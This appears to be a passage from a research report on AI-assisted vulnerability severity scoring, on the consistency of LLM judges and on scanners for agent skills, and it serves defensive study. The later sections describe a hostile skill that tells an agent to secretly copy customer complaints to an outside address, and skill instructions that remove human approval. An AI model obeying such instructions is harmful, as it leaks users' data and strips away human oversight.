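The CVSS rules are less strict on this point than Feng and colleagues suggest. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* says that the base score assumes the "reasonable worst case impact" across the places where people use the software. The official wording on harm, which CVE Find's *CVE-2020-1733* page reproduces, tells analysts to stop at "a reasonable, final outcome" that they are confident an attacker can achieve. An analyst confident that overwriting files would let an attacker plant a login key could defend a rating of High. In this case the NVD's score matched the vendor's, which supports the stricter reading. But Feng and colleagues acknowledge that CVSS does not define where an assessor should stop tracing consequences.

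Models also misjudge the Scope factor by treating great harm as evidence that an attack has crossed a security boundary. In an example from the CVSS 3.0 specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. Scope is Unchanged regardless of the damage, because Word and those files fall under the same authority. All the models in the study answered Changed, and GPT-4o argued that the attack had left the application and entered the operating system. This is the clearest of the three errors because the specification includes the correct answer.

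Finally, models misread missing information and tend to assume the worst. They often gave higher scores to reports they had described as incomplete, and GPT-4o described this as deliberate caution. For example, a report on a flaw in a software library may omit which programs call the faulty function, leaving it unclear whether an attacker could reach it over the internet or would need access to the machine. Under the NVD's worst-case policy, it would be correct to assume that the attacker could reach it over the internet.

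A calculation with the CVSS 3.1 formula shows how much these misreadings can change a severity score. Suppose anyone with an ordinary account on the e-mail agent's server can overwrite the agent's notes on past correspondence, but cannot read them or stop the agent from working. The attack is easy and requires no action by another user. The researcher's report does not mention that the attacker needs an account there, and it suggests that false notes could lead the agent to leak mail.

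| How the assessor reads the report | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 5.5 | Medium |
| Mail could leak, so harm to confidentiality is High | 7.1 | High |
| The damage is serious, so Scope is Changed | 6.5 | Medium |
| The attacker's position is missing, so assume the internet | 6.5 | Medium |
| All three misreadings | 9.6 | Critical |

Two of the misreadings leave the band unchanged on their own, but together the three turn a Medium flaw into a Critical one.

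The evidence for these causes is weaker than the evidence for the upward drift, because it comes from a handful of cases and nobody has counted how often each misreading occurs across the 240 reports. Feng and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-R1 how the reports would have to change for the vendors' scores to be correct. The edits it proposed matched the three causes, but a model's account of its own mistakes is weak evidence.

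### Why models rarely choose Low

When the prompt included an example but no step-by-step instructions, no model correctly identified more than one of the 25 Low reports, and none identified the report with a score of zero. Each model rated at most ten reports Low. Seven of the eight rated more reports High than were actually High. The word-counting method instead rated most reports Medium and never correctly identified a Critical one, so the reports alone do not explain why the models tended to rate severity too high.

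Feng and colleagues give a convincing explanation. One plausible route to serious harm is enough to justify a High rating, whereas a Low rating is justified only if no worse route exists. Reports seldom contain evidence that rules out worse routes, because researchers write them to show what an attacker can do.

Suppose a researcher shows that hidden text can make the e-mail agent reveal the subject line of one message. Before rating this Low, an assessor would need to know that the same trick cannot make the agent reveal the message body, send mail or send instructions to the calendar agent. A person with access to the system could test each possibility, but a model that has only the researcher's report must assume either that the worse attacks fail or that they work.

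Accuracy also varied by type of flaw, which fits this explanation. The median accuracy across all prompted and specially trained models was 62.5% for access-control flaws but only 28.6% for flaws that let attackers upload any file. The severity of an upload flaw depends on what the server does with the file, which the report may not mention. But most types had fewer than 20 reports, so small differences between types mean little.

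An owner who sorts findings with such a model will get little help in deciding what can wait. A release gate that blocks High and Critical findings would also stop products over minor flaws, and people might start to override it routinely.

### Accuracy by factor on 31,000 descriptions

In a larger study, *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gave six models more than 31,000 short descriptions of published flaws. It asked for the eight CVSS factor values rather than a score, so it tested how well the models read the descriptions, not their arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) did best, with an average accuracy of 78.99% per factor. Always choosing the most common value for each factor would have achieved 57.40%.

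| Factor | GPT-5 | Always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Attack vector (where the attacker must be) | 88.0% | 72.7% |
| Attack complexity | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| Integrity | 78.1% | 37.3% |
| Scope | 76.7% | 67.8% |
| Confidentiality | 76.1% | 45.4% |
| Privileges required | 71.6% | 49.5% |
| Availability | 68.0% | 39.7% |

The 79% cannot be compared with the 49.58% from the bug-bounty study, because a vector is fully correct only if all eight values are. If errors on different factors were independent, the chance of a fully correct vector would be the product of the eight accuracies:

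0.8466 × 0.8796 × 0.7161 × 0.8895 × 0.7668 × 0.7605 × 0.7810 × 0.6795 ≈ 0.147

On that assumption, GPT-5 would get the whole vector right for about 15% of flaws. The true share is probably higher, since an obscure description is likely to cause several errors in the same vector, leaving more vectors with none, but it cannot exceed 68%, the accuracy on the hardest factor. GPT-5 chose about 1.7 wrong values per flaw on average, regardless of how the errors cluster. Not every wrong value changes the severity band, as the example of the agent's notes shows, so band accuracy could be well above 15%.

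The accuracy on attack complexity is also less impressive than it looks, because about 84% of the flaws are rated Low. A model that always answered Low would come within a percentage point of GPT-5. The gains over always giving the most common answer are much larger for the three kinds of harm, where that answer is right less than half the time.

Asking several models does not help much, because they tend to fail on the same flaws. All six models got availability wrong for 28.7% of the descriptions and attack complexity wrong for 17.9%. Jafarikhah and colleagues trained a program to combine the six answers, but it raised average accuracy on a held-out test set only from 78.55% to 79.54%. They attribute many of the shared errors to descriptions that omit necessary facts, such as the privileges an attacker needs. Longer descriptions did not produce better answers, so any remedy would have to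 add the missing facts, not just more text. Some shared errors may also be mistakes in the published values, which the study treats as correct.

Published flaws and their scores may appear in a model's training data, which can contaminate any test that uses them. Jafarikhah and colleagues withheld the CVE numbers for this reason. When they included the numbers in a trial on 1,000 flaws, accuracy rose sharply because the models could recall the published vectors. A buyer who tests a scoring product on well-known flaws may therefore be measuring how well it recalls published scores.

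### Stronger models that can examine the code

Feng and colleagues say they left the newest models out of their main test because of cost and because accuracy did not rise with capability among the models they tried. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, did no better than GPT-4o. This result is a weak basis for predicting how models from late 2026 would perform.

They did try a current model, Claude Opus 5.5, on four reports, giving it a calculator program and the CVSS specification. It calculated every score correctly and gave the right answer on the Word example, though it may have remembered that from the specification. It still read too much into a report about a website that let users change their account's e-mail address without a password. It reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed. It scored the flaw 6.1,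 compared with the NVD's 3.5, and lowered this to 4.2 when the report separated claims from evidence. However, the vendor's label was 8.1, so by the main test's standard the model had rated the flaw too low.

The best evidence about stronger models comes from Anthropic's work with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. It reads the source code, runs the program, tests suspected flaws and writes a report, usually with a demonstration of the attack. This gives it much more information than a bug-bounty report contains, so it can check some of the facts that the models in the bug-bounty study had to guess.

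In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported on 198 of the model's findings that outside security experts had reviewed. The experts chose the same severity band as the model in 89% of cases and came within one band in 98%. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a figure that looks much worse. Reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model had rated High or Critical, and had confirmed only 1,094 of them (62.4%) as High or Critical.

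The April percentage is the rate of exact agreement on a severity band, whereas the May percentage is a precision, the share of the model's High and Critical flags that were right. The May denominator includes 165 findings that turned out not to be real flaws. Without those, reviewers confirmed 1,094 of 1,587 findings (69%) as High or Critical. The other 493 were real flaws that reviewers did not confirm as High or Critical, so false alarms explain only a small part of the gap. The May measure is also more lenient in one respect, because it counts a flaw as a success if the model called it Critical and the reviewers called it High.

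Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of findings. In April, Anthropic was sending only the most severe bugs to outside reviewers, after another copy of the model had filtered out minor ones. A later comparison shows how strongly selection can affect the result. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November covers 1,868 findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Exact agreement with the security firms was 88.0%, close to the April figure:

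| Claude's rating | Firm: Critical | Firm: High | Firm: Medium | Firm: Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

But the comparison includes only findings in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists flaws that the company has reported, or plans to report, to the software's maintainers. In the November table, the firms moved just 57 of Claude's High and Critical ratings down to Medium or Low. Yet by May there were already 493 real flaws whose High or Critical ratings reviewers had not confirmed. Most of those must be missing from the table, unless the firms later raised their ratings. Since Anthropic gives priority to reporting High and Critical flaws, the ones that reviewers downgrade are less likely to appear in the ledger. The 88% therefore applies to findings that have already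 been filtered in this way, and the 62% is a better guide for someone who has just received an unreviewed High rating from the model.

The selected findings were also easier to rate. The firms rated 1,222 of the 1,868 as High, so a rule that always answered High would have been right 65% of the time. Claude beat that rule by about 23 percentage points, while the best models in the bug-bounty study beat the equivalent rule by about 10. This suggests a real improvement, although the two tests used different flaws and different evidence. Anthropic describes the firms' task as reassessing the severity of what the model found, so they may have known Claude's rating when they chose their own, which could have raised agreement.

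Claude still overrates severity more often than it underrates it, rating 169 findings higher than the firms did and 56 lower. It correctly rated 27 of the 55 findings that the firms rated Low, a far better share than the older models, but it rated 26 of the other 28 High or Critical. Its Critical ratings were the least reliable. The firms agreed with only 170 of the 302.

Maintainers, who know how people use their software, disagree with Claude more than the firms do. In September 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the findings in the ledger that had both ratings. Claude had rated 91.5% of them High or Critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that severe. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but took the ratings from Anthropic's own ledger. Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply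 project-specific rules that Claude does not have when it rates a flaw. For example, a project may treat an attack as minor if it requires a setting that the manual warns against.

This explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines severity only as the assessor's rating of impact, from Low to Critical, and the ledger gives no CVSS vectors. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) had already pointed out that Claude, the firms and the maintainers may have used different standards. If they did, some of the disagreement is unrelated to how well Claude read the evidence. Vectors from all three would show whether Claude had exaggerated the harm, assumed an easier attack or applied a different scale.

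## How far repeated assessments agree

Assessors who use the same standard can give the same finding different scores, and one assessor can score it differently on two occasions. A score can change because a different person does the rating, the same model runs again, someone rewords the model's instructions, or the provider updates the model to a new version. If the e-mail agent's score rises from 6.5 to 7.4 in a month, its owner has to rule out all four causes before concluding that the agent has become more dangerous.

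### People scoring the same flaw

A fixed formula guarantees that the same values give the same score, but it does nothing to make assessors choose the same values. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who used CVSS and had done so for 6.5 years on average. Each participant scored four written descriptions of flaws with version 3.1. The team then compared some of the answers with the values that the official CVSS documents support:

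| Flaw | Factor | Supported value | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious download that attacks the Chrome browser | Attack vector | Network | about 70% |
| Malicious document that attacks Adobe Acrobat | Attack vector | Local | about 60% |
| Interception of network traffic | Attack vector | Network | about 60% |
| Script in a link the victim must click | User interaction | Required | 76% |
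| Script stored on a page the victim visits | User interaction | Required | 58% |
| SQL injection | Scope | Unchanged | about 60% |
| Either of the two script flaws | Scope | Changed | about 40% |

The Scope answers are the most worrying because they had almost nothing to do with the flaw being assessed. About 60% of participants answered Unchanged for each of the five flaws on which the team examined this factor, whether or not that was right. CVSS 4.0 has since dropped Scope, but people also disagreed about where the attacker must be and whether a victim has to act.

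The official guidance settles most of these cases, but it is spread over three documents, and about 30% of the participants had never read it. Participants who consulted it while scoring did better, but years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. One participant admitted to choosing an implausible attack vector because the formula would then produce the Low score they had already decided on.

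These figures probably overstate disagreement about an average flaw, because Wunder and colleagues chose factors and flaws that experienced assessors had called contentious, though the flaws were of common types. Wunder and colleagues also summarise an older survey of 384 people by Holm and Afridi, in which 38% of the severity ratings differed from the NVD's.

People also disagree with their own earlier answers. Nine months after the main survey, 59 participants rescored two of the flaws, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 27 went up, 24 went down and 67 stayed in the same band.

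Security training improves scoring accuracy to some extent. In *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020) gave 73 students and professionals a seminar on CVSS and then 90 minutes to score 30 flaws. They measured errors against the scores assigned by the expert group that maintains CVSS, and left out the Scope metric because even the designers of CVSS struggled to identify its correct value. Security students and professionals made fewer errors than computer science students without security training, but the professionals had no clear advantage over the security students.

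One of the flaws let an attacker take over a Windows computer with a malicious fax cover page. Allodi and colleagues print the answers of three randomly chosen participants. With Scope set to Unchanged, the CVSS 3.1 formula turns them into these scores:

| Assessor | Difference from the experts' values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group | – | 7.8 (High) |
| Security student | Privileges required: Low, not None | 7.3 (High) |
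| Professional | User interaction: None, not Required | 8.4 (High) |
| Computer science student | All seven values | 5.0 (Medium) |

The computer science student reported being confident in the answer.

### Correcting agreement for chance

A percentage of agreement can look impressive when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two assessors each decide the value of Scope for 100 findings, and each answers Unchanged 85 times:

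| | Second assessor: Unchanged | Second assessor: Changed |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor: Unchanged | 76 | 9 |
| First assessor: Changed | 9 | 6 |

They agree on 82 findings. But two people who ignored the findings and answered Unchanged at random 85% of the time would agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%. Cohen's *kappa* measures how far the assessors improve on that figure:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

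kappa = (0.82 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same 82% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.64 if both answers had been equally common, so kappas are hard to compare across sets of findings with different mixes of answers.

*Beyond the Mandate*, a study of the Agent Payments Protocol, shows why both kinds of figure are useful. It checked its AIVSS scores by having eight people from universities and industry rate 25 of the threats. Each rater chose the CVSS values and the ten agent factors, and the researchers calculated the bands from those choices. Pairs of raters got the same band 92.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. This measure is related to kappa but handles more than two raters, and here it gave partial credit for near misses.

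The 92.3% agreement is much better than the CVSS surveys would suggest. The raters had two practice examples, and the questionnaire told them which deployment to assume. But the formula also hid some of their disagreement, because the averaging in version 0.5 of AIVSS pulls most scores towards the middle. Only 8 of the 48 threats reach High in any deployment. In the threat that reuses a payment authorisation, the base is 8.9 and any factor sum from 0 to 5 gives a Medium score, so two raters could disagree about most of the agent's abilities and still count as agreeing. Version 0.8 uses a different formula, so the 92.3% does not apply to it.

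### One flaw scored 8.1 and 3.5

Published scores for the same flaw can differ much more. A flaw that Feng and colleagues gave to Claude let users change their account's e-mail address without a password. It scores 8.1 (High) on Huntr but 3.5 (Low) in the NVD. The Huntr score includes account takeover, which the reporter never claimed.

A few factor values are enough to produce such a gap. For a flaw that anyone with an ordinary account can easily exploit over the internet, the CVSS 3.1 formula gives 8.1 if harm to confidentiality and integrity is High and no victim has to act. It gives 3.5 if the only harm is Low harm to integrity and a victim does have to act. Both calculations are exact, but assessors disagree about how far they should follow the consequences of the flaw.

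Feng and colleagues compared four reports that had labels from both bodies and found that the scores differed for three of them. Two of the differences were small, 9.3 against the NVD's 8.8 and 9.4 against the NVD's 9.8. Four reports are too few to show how common such differences are, but the differences do affect the accuracy figures for models. As Feng and colleagues acknowledge, no benchmark records how far independent assessors disagree about the same report, so nobody can tell how much of the models' 50% error rate comes from the models and how much from disputable labels.

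### Repeated runs of one model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called *temperature* controls how the software chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. At zero, it always picks the most probable token.

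The *flip rate* is the share of runs that differ from the most common answer. If a model rates the e-mail agent's flaw ten times and answers High eight times and Medium twice, the flip rate is 20%. The chance that two new runs disagree is higher, at 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²), or 32%.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge*, measured flip rates for two small OpenAI models. The task was to say which of two good answers to a question was better, for 29 questions on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. None of it was security assessment. The average flip rates were:

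| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

Flip rates varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. At temperature 1, the median flip rate was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but each model's rate exceeded 20% on eight questions. An assessor could therefore learn little from a single overall figure about whether a particular borderline finding is stable.

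The flip rate does fall at temperature zero, but the measured drop is slightly too large. Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times at temperature 1 and only ten times at zero, and short series tend to understate the flip rate. A comparison in which either answer was equally likely to be chosen would show an average flip rate of about 44% over 50 runs and 38% over ten. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the two answers, so the order may have caused some flips, probably including some at temperature zero.

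The order in which answers appear can greatly affect the judgements of even much stronger models. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied bug-bounty reports) showed models pairs of answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did not keep the same preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. People were inconsistent in about a third of the complex ones. Having a model write out its criteria first reduced its inconsistency by 16%, which suggests that explicit questions help. These tasks were also outside security.

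Yagubyan's models also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, which is closer to what a severity scorer does. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a single score had a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. An error of that size would often put a score in a different CVSS band. Most answers scored above 9, where there is little room to go higher, so the spread may be wider in the middle of the scale.

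### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

Temperature zero removes the random draw, but the calculations before it can still vary:

1. To work out how probable each token is, the model adds up long lists of numbers. The computer stores each number with limited precision and rounds after every addition.
2. Rounding makes the order of addition matter. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.
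3. A provider's server handles requests from many customers together in a *batch*. The number of requests in the batch depends on how busy the service is, and the software may split up the additions differently for different batch sizes because that makes better use of the chips.
4. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at different times of day. This usually has no effect, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, the other one may come out on top.
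5. Each new token depends on the ones before it. One changed word early in the reasoning can lead to a different argument and a different severity band.

The remedy is to make the software add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Horace He of the company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). At temperature zero, 1,000 identical requests to an open model produced 80 different answers. With a fixed order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the standard software took 26 seconds, a first version with the fixed order took 55, and an improved version took 42.

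A delay of that size would be acceptable for a release decision, but only whoever runs the model can choose to accept it. A company that uses a hosted service cannot change how the provider's servers add numbers. It can set the temperature to zero if the service allows it, run borderline findings several times and report the spread of results.

### Reworded prompts and new versions

A model that answers the same prompt consistently may still change its answer when the prompt is reworded. Yagubyan tested two models on ten questions, then wrote a second prompt that asked for the same judgement in different words. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases, although each verdict came from 20 runs. More runs would not have helped, because they only establish more firmly how the model answers one wording.

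Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, did use security material. They had 37 models judge, for example, whether another model's output contained instructions for malicious code or whether a jailbreak had succeeded. They tried five kinds of prompt, and the best one depended heavily on the model, so a prompt that suits the current model may work poorly with its replacement. But the models gave yes-or-no verdicts, which are simpler than a severity score, and a single person labelled the correct answers.

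The best evidence on new versions comes from essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models mark 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules of analysis before collecting the marks, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards.

The models differed most in how strictly they marked. On the Portuguese essays, marked from 0 to 1,000, the average marks of the strictest and the most lenient model were 219 points apart. Yet all twelve correlated similarly with human marks, at between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether a model puts the essays in roughly the right order, and it stays the same if the model takes 100 points off every essay. In security, two such models could rank findings similarly for repair while one stopped far more products at a release gate.

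Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. In all five, the average mark shifted by more than chance would explain, and the largest shift was 133 points. A proportional shift on a ten-point scale would be 1.3 points, enough to move a finding from 6.0 (Medium) to 7.3 (High). Essay marks cannot show whether CVSS scores would shift as much. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so some of the change may come from the platform's software. An owner could mistake the effect of a new model or a platform update for a change in the agent.

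The provider withdrew access to one of the models during the study, so Sunkavalli could not use it for the English essays. An assessor who wants to repeat an old assessment may have the same problem, even with a complete record of the prompt and settings.

### What averaging leaves behind

Averaging several runs is the usual way to reduce random variation, and it works. In Yagubyan's experiment, a majority vote of 11 runs matched the verdict of all 50 about 95% of the time. But the 50-run verdict is only the model's most common answer, and it can be wrong.

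The arithmetic shows why. Suppose the correct score for a flaw is 5.5, and that a model scores such flaws 1.5 points too high on average, in line with the upward bias in severity ratings. Its individual runs also vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.6. Averaging *n* independent runs divides the random part by the square root of *n* and leaves the bias as it was. The typical total error is the square root of bias² + spread²:

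| Runs averaged | Random spread | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.62 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

After 100 runs the average is very close to 7.0, which is High, although the flaw is Medium. Taking a majority vote on the band can be less accurate than using a single run. If 80% of runs answer High and the rest correctly answer Medium, a majority vote of 11 runs is right only about 1% of the time, compared with 20% for a single run.

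Sunkavalli found that averaging at most two runs was enough to make a model's essay marks highly repeatable. But even averaged over three runs, the models' marks were less accurate than those of a second trained human marker on three of the four English essay sets.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a similar problem in a study of 21 models from nine providers. The models compared pairs of answers to general questions, again outside security, at temperature zero. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the most repeatable, scoring above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they also had the strongest bias towards one position in the pair. A buyer who tested only repeatability would have missed this bias. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased model would have chosen each position half the time, but Qwen chose one of them about 69% of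 the time.

Norman and colleagues also warn that percentage agreement makes the models look better than they are. On one widely used test, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human experts 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. The gap between these figures overstates the effect of chance, because the percentage leaves out cases that the experts called a tie. If two answers are equally common, 84.9% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.70, so chance probably accounts for less than half of the gap. The models' rankings also depended on the test. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on that test but the twentieth-highest on a harder one, which is a good reason not to choose a security scorer from a general ranking.

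Using several different models can cancel opposing biases, such as one model's strictness and another's leniency, but not a bias they share. The models that assessed bug-bounty reports mostly scored them too high. To remove a shared bias, somebody has to adjust the scores against an outside standard. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays with human marks were enough to correct most of the error that such an adjustment can remove. A security team could do the same with findings that experts have scored, but it would first have to decide which experts to follow. If its sample included the e-mail flaw, the adjustment would depend on whether the team took the correct score to be 8.1 or 3.5.

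## What fixed rules miss and what language models find

A weakness that nobody detects gets no score, so an owner with a sound formula and careful assessors can still release a dangerous agent. Agent skills are useful for comparing detection methods because the websites that distribute them often run several kinds of scanner on the same files. Much of the evidence comes from ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw.

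### Three ways to inspect a skill

Suppose the owner of the e-mail agent installs a skill for answering complaints. Its instructions, written in ordinary language, tell the agent to copy every complaint to an outside address for "quality review" and not to bother the user with the details. A scanner can examine the skill in three ways:

- **Pattern rules** search the text and code for fixed strings, or for templates that match many similar strings. They can find a command that deletes files, a password left in a script or a download from an untrusted site.
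- **Malware reputation services** compare files and web addresses with records of known threats. ClawHub uses VirusTotal, which collects the verdicts of about seventy antivirus engines.
- **Model-based scanners** have a language model read the skill and judge whether its instructions are dangerous or go beyond its stated purpose.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes what each method tends to miss. Pattern rules do not account for purpose or context. VirusTotal misses a skill's excessive authority and undisclosed behaviour. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that combines rules with a language model, has no access to malware records and does not observe what a skill does when it runs.

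The complaints skill would probably pass the first two checks. It contains no malicious program, and if the outside address is new, no reputation service has a record of it. A rule that flagged every instruction to send mail would also flag every legitimate mail skill. Whether the instruction is dangerous depends on who owns the address and whether the company knows about the copies. A language model cannot look up the owner, but it can detect that the skill's description never mentions the copies.

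Rules about particular phrases can also fail because the same words can have opposite effects. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, give the example of an instruction to publish software changes without confirmation, which removes a human check under the heading "Workflow" but imposes one under the heading "Never". People can also word the same instruction in many ways. Sanko and Tian wrote 36 patterns for phrases about human oversight and estimated that these matched only 32% of the instructions that loosen oversight. The patterns missed "No approval needed", for example. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 75%.

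Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrap*, compared the methods on skills whose status they knew. They gave six scanners 91 malicious skill packages and 50 harmless ones:

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills flagged (of 91) | Harmless skills flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Reputation | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco | Rules | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench | Rules | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench | Rules and model | 44 | 3 |
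| SkillScan | Rules and model | 50 | 4 |
| AgentTrap's own | Model | 80 | 2 |

All three scanners that used a model found more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than either set of rules. The harmless skills did jobs that need powerful tools, such as browser automation, so rules that react to those tools were likely to flag some of them.

The test put VirusTotal at a disadvantage because Zhuang and colleagues made 81 of the 91 malicious skills themselves, by adding attacks to popular harmless ones, and no antivirus company could have had a record of those packages. VirusTotal may still be good at finding malware that is already in circulation. The test also favoured AgentTrap's own scanner, because the team that built the attacks wrote the scanner's prompt. The result of 80 shows what a model can find when its instructions describe the right kinds of attack. The results of 44 and 50 are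 better guides to how well a scanner designed by somebody else would do.

### An audit of real skills

Skills in a registry are harder to judge than test cases because nobody knows in advance which ones are dangerous. In their audit *After the Party* (September 2026), Xiong and Zhang had human reviewers decide. They started with 61,990 ClawHub skills that had a verdict from three scanners: a set of pattern rules, VirusTotal and a model-based scanner. They kept only the 276 whose exact contents they could match to an archive, so that the reviewers judged the same files as the scanners. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of these, and none had flagged the other 154.

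Xiong and Zhang drew 180 skills from this pool. Two people with experience in software security labelled each one independently, without seeing the scanners' results, and then settled their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, such as a threat to privacy or money, but not just because it had powerful abilities. The reviewers flagged 69 of the 180, and Xiong and Zhang weighted the cases to represent the whole pool.

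The audit reports three rates for each scanner. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right, *sensitivity* is the share of real problems that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless skills that it leaves unflagged.

| Scanner | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 74.8% | 21.7% | 95.4% |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% | 25.1% | 84.5% |
| Model-based | 67.4% | 61.1% | 81.3% |

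The model's advantage in sensitivity is much too large to be due to chance. The 95% interval for sensitivity is 53% to 70% for the model and 17% to 27% for the rules. The intervals for precision overlap widely, so the audit does not show that a flag from the rules is more likely to be correct than one from the model.

Counts make the trade-off easier to see. The three rates together imply that about 39% of the skills in the pool had a real problem. Suppose, then, that a company scans 1,000 skills of which 390 have a real problem and 610 are harmless:

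| Scanner | Real problems found | Real problems missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 85 | 305 | 28 |
| VirusTotal | 98 | 292 | 94 |
| Model-based | 238 | 152 | 114 |
| Any of the three | 255 | 135 | 187 |

The model finds nearly three times as many problems as the rules but raises four times as many false alarms. The last row uses Xiong and Zhang's finding that 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged still deserved a flag. The scanners left 154 of the 276 skills in the pool unflagged, or 558 in every 1,000, and about 135 of those 558 deserved a flag. Running all three scanners would therefore find only about 17 more problems than the model alone and raise about 73 more false alarms. The sample is too small to measure these differences precisely, but it gives little support to the idea that adding scanners closes the gaps.

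The share of real problems matters as much as the choice of scanner. If only 50 of the 1,000 skills had a real problem and the scanners' sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the results would be:

| Scanner | Real problems found | Real problems missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 11 | 39 | 44 | 20% |
| Model-based | 31 | 19 | 178 | 15% |

A team that could review only about 50 skills might then choose the rules because it could review nearly all of their 55 flags, although it would miss most of the problems. Nobody knows which table better represents the whole registry, because the 276 skills were those that matched an archive, not a random sample.

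### How rarely scanners agree

Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, a set of pattern rules and SkillSpector on a much larger scale, using 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. At least one scanner flagged each of 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

Much of this disagreement arises because the scanners flag skills at different rates. SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills, while VirusTotal and the rules each flagged less than 8%. SkillSpector therefore accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged, and all three could have flagged at most 6.6% of skills in common. But VirusTotal and the rules agreed poorly too, although they flagged similar numbers of skills. VirusTotal flagged 13% of the skills that the rules flagged, compared with just under 8% of all skills. Their kappa, which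 measures agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.05.

The dataset also includes a final verdict on each skill, and the scanners seem to specialise in different threats. Of the 206 skills judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Of the 25,504 judged suspicious, a milder verdict, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. This fits their designs, since VirusTotal looks for known malware and SkillSpector for risky instructions.

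However, the verdicts cannot show which scanner was right, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of them and ClawHub's review process gave it the results of all three scanners as evidence. GPT-5.5 may have judged a skill malicious partly because VirusTotal had flagged it. Koc and colleagues, who work for NVIDIA and the foundation behind OpenClaw, acknowledge that the verdicts are no substitute for human labels and suggest adding them. The overlap figures are unaffected because they do not depend on the verdicts.

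A flag can also be a false alarm that a little background would clear up. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and the code-hosting site GitHub. Between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills failed, depending on the scanner and marketplace. VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills in this study's March 2026 data, but under 8% in the May dataset. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, and all five flagged 33.

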